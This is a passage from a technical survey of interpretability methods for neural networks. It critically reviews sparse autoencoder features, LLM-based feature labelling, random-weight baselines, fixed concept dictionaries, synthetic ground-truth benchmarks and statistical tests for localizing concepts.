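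The chunks also fit many hidden states loosely. In layer 10, the cosine similarity between a state and its best chunk was typically around 0.5. The method assigns every state to some chunk even if the fit is poor, so these chunks are not the tight balls described in the definition. Each chunk also describes the state at a single token. The earlier version lists finding chunks that span several tokens as future work.

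A chunk could correlate perfectly with the standard tag for possessive endings without representing possession. These endings are nearly always written "'s", as in "Emma's", so the chunk might respond only to that string. Researchers could check this by testing the chunk on sentences such as "she's late", where "'s" is short for "is".

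## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues compared their "cheese" chunks with general-purpose features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers call an SAE's learned features its dictionary and hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

### How an autoencoder rewrites a hidden state

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes a hidden state h and calculates how active each feature is:

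f = σ(Eh + b)

The matrix E has one row of learned weights for each feature, and b is a list of learned constants. The function σ sets most of the results to zero. The simplest version sets negative values to zero, and a version called TopK keeps only the k largest values. The result f is a list of activations, one per feature.

The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from these activations:

ĥ = Df + c

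Each column of the matrix D is a feature's direction, which is a pattern of numbers. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder adds the feature's direction to the rebuilt state in proportion to its activation. The list c contains more learned constants.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. TopK needs no penalty because k limits the number of active features. Researchers choose the dictionary size before training.

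Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and all the constants are zero, it calculates 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) exactly. A dictionary with only the first two features could also rebuild this state exactly by using both. The two dictionaries describe the same hidden state in different units, and because the rebuilding error is zero for both, it gives no reason to prefer either.

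### Accurate rebuilding without the right features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features by training to reconstruct the model's hidden states, so a low reconstruction error mainly shows that the training worked. Citing that error as proof that the features are the model's own units would be circular.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions. Each state had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the directions. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these states, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

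When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the hidden states but recovered almost none of the true features. Always guessing the average state would explain 0% of the variance, and perfect reconstruction would explain 100%. BatchTopK, one of the three, had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The fourth SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the true features, so the task was solvable.

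In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another, so these percentages may not apply to language models. But the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild hidden states fairly well from the wrong units.

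### Different dictionary sizes, different units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They mainly studied eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

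Stitching is a method for testing whether a dictionary is complete. It involves adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which the reconstruction now includes twice.

Features of the first kind usually had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary were new compared with the 768-feature one, and adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

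One of the new features responded to the phrase "make sure". The most similar features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

The team chose the threshold of 0.7 after looking at how the error changed, and used 0.4 for two SAEs of Google's Gemma 2 2B, so the number of new features depends partly on this choice. But the fall in error shows that the smaller dictionary missed some information in the hidden states, though it doesn't establish whether GPT-2 uses that information.

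When two GPT-2 dictionaries were the same size, 94% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other, so the differences between dictionaries of different sizes seem to come mostly from size rather than from chance in training. This may not hold for every SAE, since Korznikov and colleagues cite other studies in which the features depended heavily on the random starting weights.

### Splitting the Einstein feature

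A larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's features with combinations of them, rather than only adding the features that were missing. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, and a blue square would activate two, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. Training rewards fewer active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

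To find out whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE describes each feature as a combination of a few simpler ones. They applied it to the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features, using 2,304 meta-features, of which about four were active for each original feature. Some of the results:

| Original feature | Meta-features |
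|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues, activities and actions |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini received descriptions of the feature's active meta-features and had to pick the feature's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options described random features, so a rough match of topic was often enough. GPT-4o-mini had also written all the descriptions, and it had seen the feature's description when describing that feature's meta-features. Seeing it probably had little effect, because each meta-feature covered about 85 features on average.

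The split is also incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The meta-features may not be atomic either, since they also come from an SAE. They closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with a dictionary of similar size. A researcher would therefore find an "Einstein" unit with the large dictionary, but units such as "scientist" and "Germany" with a small one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

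### How language models label features

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read examples of each, so researchers usually have language models label them. One model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a feature strongly and writes a short description. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict the feature's activity on passages the explainer has not seen.

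In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini was both the explainer and the judge. The explainer received up to 15 passages per feature. The judge then received 100 others, half of which activated the feature, and the score was the share it classified correctly. Guessing would give 0.5.

Scoring a feature's short description on held-out text tests whether the description predicts when the feature is active. The names for clusters of reasoning steps were never tested this way. The score does not measure whether the model uses the feature, and it also depends on the explainer, the judge and the choice of passages.

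A poor score may result from a flaw in the explainer rather than in the feature. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, point out that descriptions vary with the prompt, the explainer's training and the text dataset. Explainers sometimes miss what triggers a feature or give vague descriptions such as "variety of words on variety of topics".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid the explainer for some features by deriving descriptions from the learned weights. They look for tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, then run the model to check that these tokens activate the feature. They developed the method for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its hidden states. For features that respond to particular tokens in any context, the descriptions were at least as good as those from the usual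 procedure. However, many features depend on context, and the team still used a language model to judge the descriptions.

The judge can also score well for the wrong reason, as Chen found with a rule that only counted marked tokens. The score depends on the choice of passages too. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to Socrates and also to Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample of text would probably contain neither. A judge given the description "Socrates" would then always answer that the feature is inactive and get a perfect score, even though the description omits Los Angeles.

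Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages solves this problem but can make the test easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with the feature's topic, so even a vague description is enough to rule them out.

### Features that miss similar text

A feature's description also suggests that the feature is active on everything that fits the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

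In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, 82 of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) were active on no more than a fifth. These features are a small minority, but their explanation scores did not indicate the problem.

To check whether the new passages were simply poor imitations, annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. At least one annotator was a study author, but the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

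Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, ranging from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and from 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. The general feature then no longer covers the concept in its label.

Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that depend on longer passages, which removed 51% of the features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest. The figures therefore describe only the more common and simpler features.

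### Comparing trained autoencoders with partly random ones

High scores would mean little if features that had learned almost nothing could score as well. To test for this, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version had a fixed random decoder, so training could change when a feature was active but not its direction. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could change only each feature's activation threshold and what the feature contributed when active. The third let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

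They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several tests. One test measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Another tries to edit one fact without affecting others, for example moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The table shows the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs:

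| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 for identifying concepts and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained SAEs, but the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The baseline with the random decoder was the best of the three at identifying concepts and the worst at editing, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything.

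Across three layers from two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Each SAE had only three runs, so the non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal.

Some of the close results on editing are weak evidence either way. The score averages two measures, whether the intended fact changed and whether the others stayed the same. An edit that changed nothing would fail the first and pass the second, scoring about 0.5. On a later layer of the same model, the trained BatchTopK scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509, so none of them seems to have edited much.

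The third baseline is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature's direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random start, but training can still move a decoder direction much closer to the feature. For example, adding 0.8 times the starting direction to 0.6 times a feature's direction at right angles to it gives a direction that obeys the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

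The SAE with a random encoder is the most relevant baseline for the explanation score, because the score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. About 30% of this baseline's features scored above 0.7. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, and the SAE whose decoder stayed near its initial values averaged 0.88. A good explanation score for one feature is therefore weak evidence that training found a real unit, although the average score distinguishes the trained SAE from the one with a random encoder.

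Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test.

A different control is to train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) for the finding that SAEs produce features even in such a model. Researchers can use this control to see what the language model's own training adds, and a partly random SAE to see what training the dictionary adds.

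### Five criteria for a good dictionary

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers have collected tests for SAEs without first agreeing on what the features are for. They propose that a dictionary should provide atomic interpretable units, the basic items to which an explanation assigns credit. Ideally, each feature would match one concept and each concept one feature. From this they derive four criteria, and add a fifth because people cannot follow an explanation with thousands of parts:

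| Criterion | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two features stand for the same concept | Similarity of decoder directions |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | Rebuilding error |
| Monosemanticity | No feature mixes unrelated concepts | Predicting activity from a description |
| No dead units | Every feature is sometimes active | How often each feature is active |
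| Sparsity | Few features are active at once | Average number of active features |

The measures are only indirect. A low rebuilding error, for example, is poor evidence of completeness, as the artificial hidden states showed.

Choosing a dictionary size is also a problem for this framework. A dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts must leave some concepts out or combine several in one feature, and one with more must contain duplicates or dead features. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, and it depends on how finely a researcher wants to divide concepts.

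Zhang and Wang acknowledge that researchers can directly check whether features match concepts only where the concepts are known, as in artificial data. For an ordinary language model, the explanation score provides indirect evidence, and the score depends on the level of detail, the text, the explainer and the judge. Even a dictionary that met all five criteria might not show what causes the model's behaviour, because later layers may not use the features.

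### The most active features

An average over all features can hide problems in the most important ones. Zhang and Wang measured each feature's dominance, its average share of the total activation. In the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation.

The judge also has a new task, which is to rank three passages with low, medium and high activation of the feature, using only the feature's description. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. For all 80 artificial features tested, the correct description scored higher on this task than one that swapped the medium and high cases. On tests that only check whether a feature is active, the correct description scored higher for at most 22 of the 80.

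Zhang and Wang applied this test to more than 600 SAEs. The judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it. It was larger for BatchTopK (61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant) and slightly reversed for two other designs. In 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, the dominant features were also less likely to be active for only one concept, so the result does not depend entirely on using language models as judges.

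Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted a redundant link between two features if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the typical SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant links per feature as the average for all active features.

Features with high dominance have been described as contributing most to the model's computation, but dominance measures a feature's share of the sparse autoencoder's activity, not its effect on the model's output. A feature could be very active and still have little influence on what the model writes.

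Units can be hard to count when features are redundant. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only 7 times together, so a researcher looking at their activity would call them two units. However, their decoder directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's hidden states, both made the same target word, "aim", more likely in most of the 18 prompts they tested. Judged by this effect, the two features look more like one unit. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding.

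### One set of features for a whole passage

The SAEs described so far produce a separate list of activations for every token. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this favours features for words and formatting. For example, a feature that seems to detect a change of plan in a model's reasoning might respond only to the word "wait", which also occurs in "Please wait by the entrance".

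Some SAEs produce one list of activations for a whole span of text by averaging the hidden states of the span's tokens and encoding the average. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs this average. The Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of a neighbouring span from the same document, which should favour information that the two spans share over exact wording. A third version combines both tasks.

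Wang and colleagues fixed the span lengths in advance at 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens instead of deriving boundaries from the hidden states. This avoids the circularity of embedding-based segmentation, but a span may begin or end mid-sentence. The study provides evidence about features for passages of these lengths, not about where a model or a reader would divide the text.

Wang and colleagues compared these SAEs with two ordinary ones. All were trained on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B-Base and had 65,536 features each. For 1,000 random features per SAE, a language model read ten passages that activated the feature strongly. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a concept and no simple rule about wording could explain the pattern. In the Mean-Chunk SAE, 34.8% of the features passed, compared with 17.2% in the BatchTopK SAE.

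Part of this gain is expected, because averaging over a passage removes much of the detail about individual words. Wang and colleagues also ran a standard labelling test, in which they told the explainer to describe the passage as a whole rather than look for a trigger token. That instruction suits features learned from whole passages, but a feature that accurately detects one token could get a poor description.

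The test of reasoning has a similar bias. Mean-Chunk's feature for backtracking, or revising an earlier choice, detected 66% of passages whose usual cue words had been removed, compared with less than 5% for both ordinary SAEs. But the researchers chose which words to remove partly by looking at what activated the ordinary SAEs. They acknowledge this and argue that the test reflects real searches for reasoning that lacks obvious cues.

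The search results do not depend on a language model's judgement. The task was to match a passage with another from the same document, chosen from 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better of the ordinary SAEs. Cross-Chunk had an advantage because it had learned to predict neighbouring passages, but that training also makes it useful for such searches. All the SAEs in the comparison were fully trained, so it is unclear how much of the score a partly random one would reach.

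### Useful features that are not unique

Leask and colleagues argue that features can be useful even if they are not a model's canonical units. A researcher can try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that works best for the task. Their own tests support choosing by task, because no size was best on all eight datasets when they used single features to identify concepts, such as whether a product review is positive.

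This defence replaces a claim about the model's units with a claim about performance. Researchers can test the performance claim by comparing SAEs with other methods, and the results have been mixed. Korznikov and colleagues cite *AxBench* (2025), which found that even simple methods were better than SAEs at steering a language model's output. Wang and colleagues' search results are more encouraging, but they mainly compare one kind of SAE with another.

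Someone who only wants to find passages about Einstein can use whichever dictionary finds the most of them. To claim that the model itself uses "Einstein" as one unit, researchers would also need to intervene on the model. They could add the whole Einstein direction to its hidden states in one run, and only the directions for "scientist", "Germany" and the other parts in another. If both had the same effect on the output, the larger dictionary's separate Einstein feature would be a convenient description of those parts together, not a separate unit in the model.

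## Units and answers fixed before the model is examined

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the same hidden states it is supposed to explain. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the units before they look at the model. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) introduces DictXAI, which takes this approach. Its units, called elements, are patterns in the input, such as pen strokes in an image. The same dictionary of elements therefore works for any model that takes the same kind of input.

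### An exact copy of the input

DictXAI first rewrites an input x as a mixture of a few elements. It chooses the weights α that minimise

½‖Σ α(j)d(j) − x‖² + λ Σ |α(j)|

Here d(j) is the jth element. The first term measures how far the mixture is from the input, and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. A sparse autoencoder has a similar objective, but DictXAI keeps its elements fixed and solves the optimization problem separately for each input instead of training an encoder.

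The mixture usually misses part of the input, and a model might respond differently to an incomplete copy. DictXAI therefore adds the missing part as one more element, the residual d(0) = x − Σ α(j)d(j). The total is now exactly x, so the model's output f(x) stays the same. The last step attributes this output to the elements. The simplest of several ways to do this is occlusion, which subtracts one element and records how much the output falls:

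R(j) = f(x) − f(x − α(j)d(j))

In this invented example, an image has four pixels with the values (5, 3, 2, 1), in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. The dictionary contains a top bar, (1, 1, 0, 0), and a left bar, (1, 0, 1, 0). If λ is very small, the best weights are about 3 and 2. The mixture is then (5, 3, 2, 0) and the residual is (0, 0, 0, 1). The model's output is the top right pixel plus five times the bottom right pixel, so f(x) = 8.

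| Element | Part subtracted | Output without it | Score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bar | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Left bar | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 3 | 5 |

The residual makes up less than 3% of the image, measured by squared pixel values, but it accounts for 5 of the 8 points. When a fixed dictionary lacks a pattern that the model uses, the credit for that pattern goes to the unnamed residual, so a small reconstruction error does not show that the residual is unimportant. Researchers should report the residual's own score, because it shows how much the dictionary leaves unexplained.

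The scores add up to 8 only because this model is so simple. If either of two elements were enough for a prediction, removing just one would change nothing, so each would score zero. DictXAI also works with methods that always divide the whole output among the elements and the residual.

### Learned strokes and calculated stripes

Schnake and colleagues compared two dictionaries on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. One had 800 elements learned from MNIST training images, most of which look like pieces of pen strokes. The other had about 10,000 Gabor filters, small striped patches that a formula defines by angle, size and position. The average squared error on 1,000 test images was 0.017 for the learned elements and 0.032 for the Gabor filters.

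The calculated dictionary was more than twelve times as large as the learned one and still had almost twice the error. Its advantage is that its elements have known angles and positions, so nobody has to guess what each one represents. The learned elements avoid circularity because they come from the images and not from the model under study, but researchers have to inspect and name them, and those names need the same checks as names for clusters.

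### Removing a planted shortcut

A network can give right answers by relying on a cue unrelated to the task. To create such a cue, Schnake and colleagues added a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every training image of a 6. They used these images both to train networks and to learn a dictionary. They then subtracted from the images the dictionary elements whose attributions overlapped most with the mark, and trained new networks on the cleaned images. In the test images, the marks were equally common on all digits, so relying on them did not help.

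The new networks came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on unmarked images for the stripe and within 0.2 points for the signature. They matched those networks for the dotted line. The best results required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the elements, while a method that scored individual pixels did best after removing 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels.

The researchers gave every method the location of the mark, so the test shows that the dictionary can separate a known cue from a digit, but not that it would reveal an unknown one. The result may also reflect the images more than the first network. A useful control would be to choose elements by how much their pixels overlap with the mark, ignoring the network. If this cleaned the images equally well, the attributions would have contributed nothing.

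An experiment with heart recordings tests an explanation more directly. The network classified the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, as narrow or wide. Schnake and colleagues used a dictionary of 300,000 calculated waveforms and found signs that the network detects wide spikes and outputs "narrow" when it detects none. If so, noise that hides the spikes should shift its outputs towards "narrow". Moderate noise did, although extreme noise had the opposite effect. Correctly predicting the result of an intervention is evidence about the model, but one such prediction is not strong evidence when the outputs could shift in only two directions.

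### What a dictionary for text would need

DictXAI requires fixed-size inputs and does not yet work on raw text. A version for text could start from a fixed list of words and phrases, such as a medical vocabulary. A program would cover each text with as few entries as possible and treat the uncovered tokens as the residual. In "treatment for type 2 diabetes", it might find the entry "type 2 diabetes" and leave "treatment for" as the residual.

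Scoring the entry would be harder. Subtracting a faint stripe from an image still leaves an image, but deleting "type 2 diabetes" from a text leaves a fragment, so part of any change in the output would come from the odd input. Replacing the phrase with the name of another disease would keep the text natural, but the score would depend on the replacement. Researchers could instead subtract vectors from the model's hidden states, as in other interventions, but they would have to use the model to translate each entry into a vector.

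Such a list would contain only units that people already find meaningful. It would not show whether the model treats "type 2 diabetes" as one unit, since the output could change just as much if the model processed the words separately. Researchers would still need an experiment like the repetition test on "unhappiness" to find out.

### Known answers in artificial data

Researchers can also fix the right answer in advance by making the data themselves. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) note that the "right answer" can mean either the features that determined the labels in the data or the features that the trained model relies on. They measure the features that the model relies on.

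Their starting point is FunnyBirds, an existing collection of artificial birds whose beak, wings, tail and other parts determine the species. Suppose a species has both a distinctive beak and distinctive wings. A model may learn to recognise it by the beak alone, and a correct explanation should then give the wings no importance, even though they helped to define the species. The framework measures the importance of part j as

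g(j) = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Removing a part from a real photograph creates an unnatural image, but here the model was trained on images of birds with missing parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to black silhouettes, outlines converted into time series, and inputs of three numbers. They compared the measured importance with the output of nine explanation methods, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match.

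No method scored above 0.38 on the silhouettes or above 0.53 on the time series. On the three numbers, the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each number, scored 0.98, and the next best method scored 0.78.

The choice of units explains part of the low scores. Two of the methods used for silhouettes, LIME and KernelSHAP, score whole regions of an image, which a separate program had marked out beforehand. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, these regions separated the bird from the background, but the methods still failed to give the right importance to individual parts. If a region covers both the beak and the wings, these methods can't give them different scores.

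The gradient scored well because of how importance was defined. For the three numbers, "removing" a feature meant lowering it by one step out of 100. The effect of such a small step is almost exactly proportional to the gradient, so the gradient was nearly guaranteed a high score. Similarly, a method that removed the birds' parts one at a time would be right by definition, because the formula for g(j) is the occlusion formula. The reference is independent of the methods' calculations, but methods that share its definition of importance still have an advantage.

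### Four concepts in generated sentences

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether interpretability methods can separate known concepts in language models. A grammar produced about 382,000 training sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers could also make two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

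Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. Predicting a concept as well as possible generally took about ten features. Probes, which learned from the labels, usually matched the concepts much better than single features did.

The features had looked well separated, but intervening on one also affected other concepts. For each value of a concept, such as "past tense", the team took the best-matching feature and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They measured the effects with probes in the last layer. Selectivity is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on the values of the other three concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine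 values, so a typical single side effect was still smaller than the intended one.

When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects. Features can therefore act without interfering with each other even though each one changes several concepts, so a test for interference alone would not have revealed the problem.

The labels describe how the grammar built the sentences, but Pythia and Gemma had learned from ordinary text. If sentiment and subject area are entangled in these models, even a perfect method could not change one without the other. The side effects might then accurately reflect the model rather than a fault in the autoencoder. The large change to each feature may also have contributed to the side effects.

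Failures on planted structure generalize to ordinary models better than successes do. If a method cannot isolate four labelled concepts in simple sentences, there is little reason to trust it to isolate thousands in unrestricted text. A success shows only that the method can work when the concepts are few, clearly defined and easy to vary. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text identified the four concepts about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, which suggests that the narrow training text was not the main obstacle. But ordinary text also contains concepts with no clear boundaries between them, and Mueller and colleagues did not test any of these.

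### Testing groups of units with a limit on false findings

Researchers who take their units from the model can use statistical methods to keep selecting the units separate from testing them. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces one such method, CUTTIE, which uses three separate samples: one to train the network, one to group its neurons or other units, and one to test the groups.

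On the second sample, CUTTIE sorts the units of a layer into a tree. Strongly correlated units share a small branch, small branches join into larger ones, and the whole layer is at the top. On the third sample, it tests whether each group carries information about the target, the quantity the network predicts, beyond what the rest of the layer already provides. It predicts both the target and the group's activity from the other units, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated.

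Testing starts at the top and continues into a branch only if the group above it has passed. The p-value limit is stricter for smaller groups. With an error rate of 5% and a layer of M units, a group of size s passes if its p-value is at most 0.05 × s / M. In a layer of eight units, the limit is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.025 for a group of four and 0.00625 for a single unit.

These limits keep the probability of any false finding in the layer at or below 5%. The first false finding on any path down the tree must be a group that carries no extra information, although every larger group above it does. Such groups cannot overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M, and their separate error rates add up to at most 5%.

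Gao and colleagues showed that holding out data does not make a test of clusters valid if the held-out values are also used to assign observations to clusters. CUTTIE avoids this problem because it groups units instead of observations. Every group is fixed before the third sample is used, and the test concerns the target, not the distances that formed the groups.

In a simulation with planted DNA patterns, the share of runs in which CUTTIE made a false finding stayed close to 5%. Picking the units with the highest relevance, a measure of how much a unit contributes to the output, included at least one wrong unit in almost every run. When two units detected patterns that usually occurred together, CUTTIE could often identify the pair with far less data than it needed to identify either one. It can therefore report that a group matters without identifying which member is the real unit.

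The researchers then applied the procedure to a network that predicts DNA accessibility in 12 types of zebrafish cell from the DNA sequence. CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units. Many of them responded to patterns that match known binding sites in an independent database, often for proteins active in the corresponding cell type. The error control covers the selection but not this matching. The proportion of matches among the 240 unselected units would be a good baseline.

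The meaning of a positive result depends on what the researchers measure. If they use activations, it shows that the units carry extra information about the target, but, much as with a probe, it doesn't show whether the network uses that information. If they use relevance scores, it also shows that the network relies on the units. Neither result proves that the detected patterns cause the outcome. For a language model, the observations in the third sample would also have to be independent, for example one word from each of many documents instead of every word in a novel.

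### The case against a fixed right answer

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that explanations shouldn't have to match a fixed reference, because the right explanation depends on the model. If two models reach the same prediction in different ways, a single reference explanation for that input will be wrong for at least one of them. In image recognition, for example, researchers often score an explanation highly for highlighting the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it.

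They also object to tests that alter the input, because the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be irrelevant to its behaviour on real ones. Their own score, AXE, uses only real data. It takes the features ranked highest in an explanation, finds the data points most similar to the original input in those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for that input. Suppose a model outputs yes whenever the first of two features is positive and ignores the second. Neighbours chosen by the first feature nearly always predict the model's output correctly, while those chosen by the second do so about half the time. AXE therefore gives a score of about 1.0 to an explanation that names the first feature and 0.5 to one that names the second.

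Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that decided by race or sex but had been altered to make common explanation methods attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. AXE scored the accurate explanation higher than the misleading ones in all ten comparisons. Two scores based on altered inputs failed to do so in three and seven of the ten, respectively.

AXE has its own weakness, because it measures how well features predict the model's output, not whether the model uses them. If the second feature were nearly a copy of the first, both explanations would score about 1.0 even though the model still ignored the second. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. The artificial birds offer a way to test use by removing parts, and the removal isn't unrealistic because the model has learned from birds with missing parts.

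Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, go further and argue that ordinary models have no true concept labels to recover. What researchers can discover depends on how they interact with the model. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, researchers cannot tell whether a model separates sentiment from topic without examples in which one changes and the other does not. The evidence narrows the possible explanations to those that the available tests cannot tell apart, and stronger tests leave fewer of them.

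Both arguments concern the claim about the model. They are good reasons not to treat a treebank or a dictionary as the correct list of a model's units, but they do not weaken the use of such references for the claim about people. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 does not change whether readers see "type 2 diabetes" as one phrase, so a reference for that question should stay the same for every model. Joshi and colleagues also point out that a model may contain structure that people have no words for. An intervention could confirm such a unit, but a human reference never could.

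Their argument also leaves planted answers useful for testing the method, since such a test does not require ordinary models to have a true list of concepts.

### A second model as judge

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often ask another language model to judge units. Rawal and colleagues' argument implies that a second model's boundaries are little evidence of how the first one works. Those boundaries could still replace human judgement if the second model did not share the first one's mistakes.

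Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with questions about meaning, which are closer to judging phrases than exam questions are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the vote.

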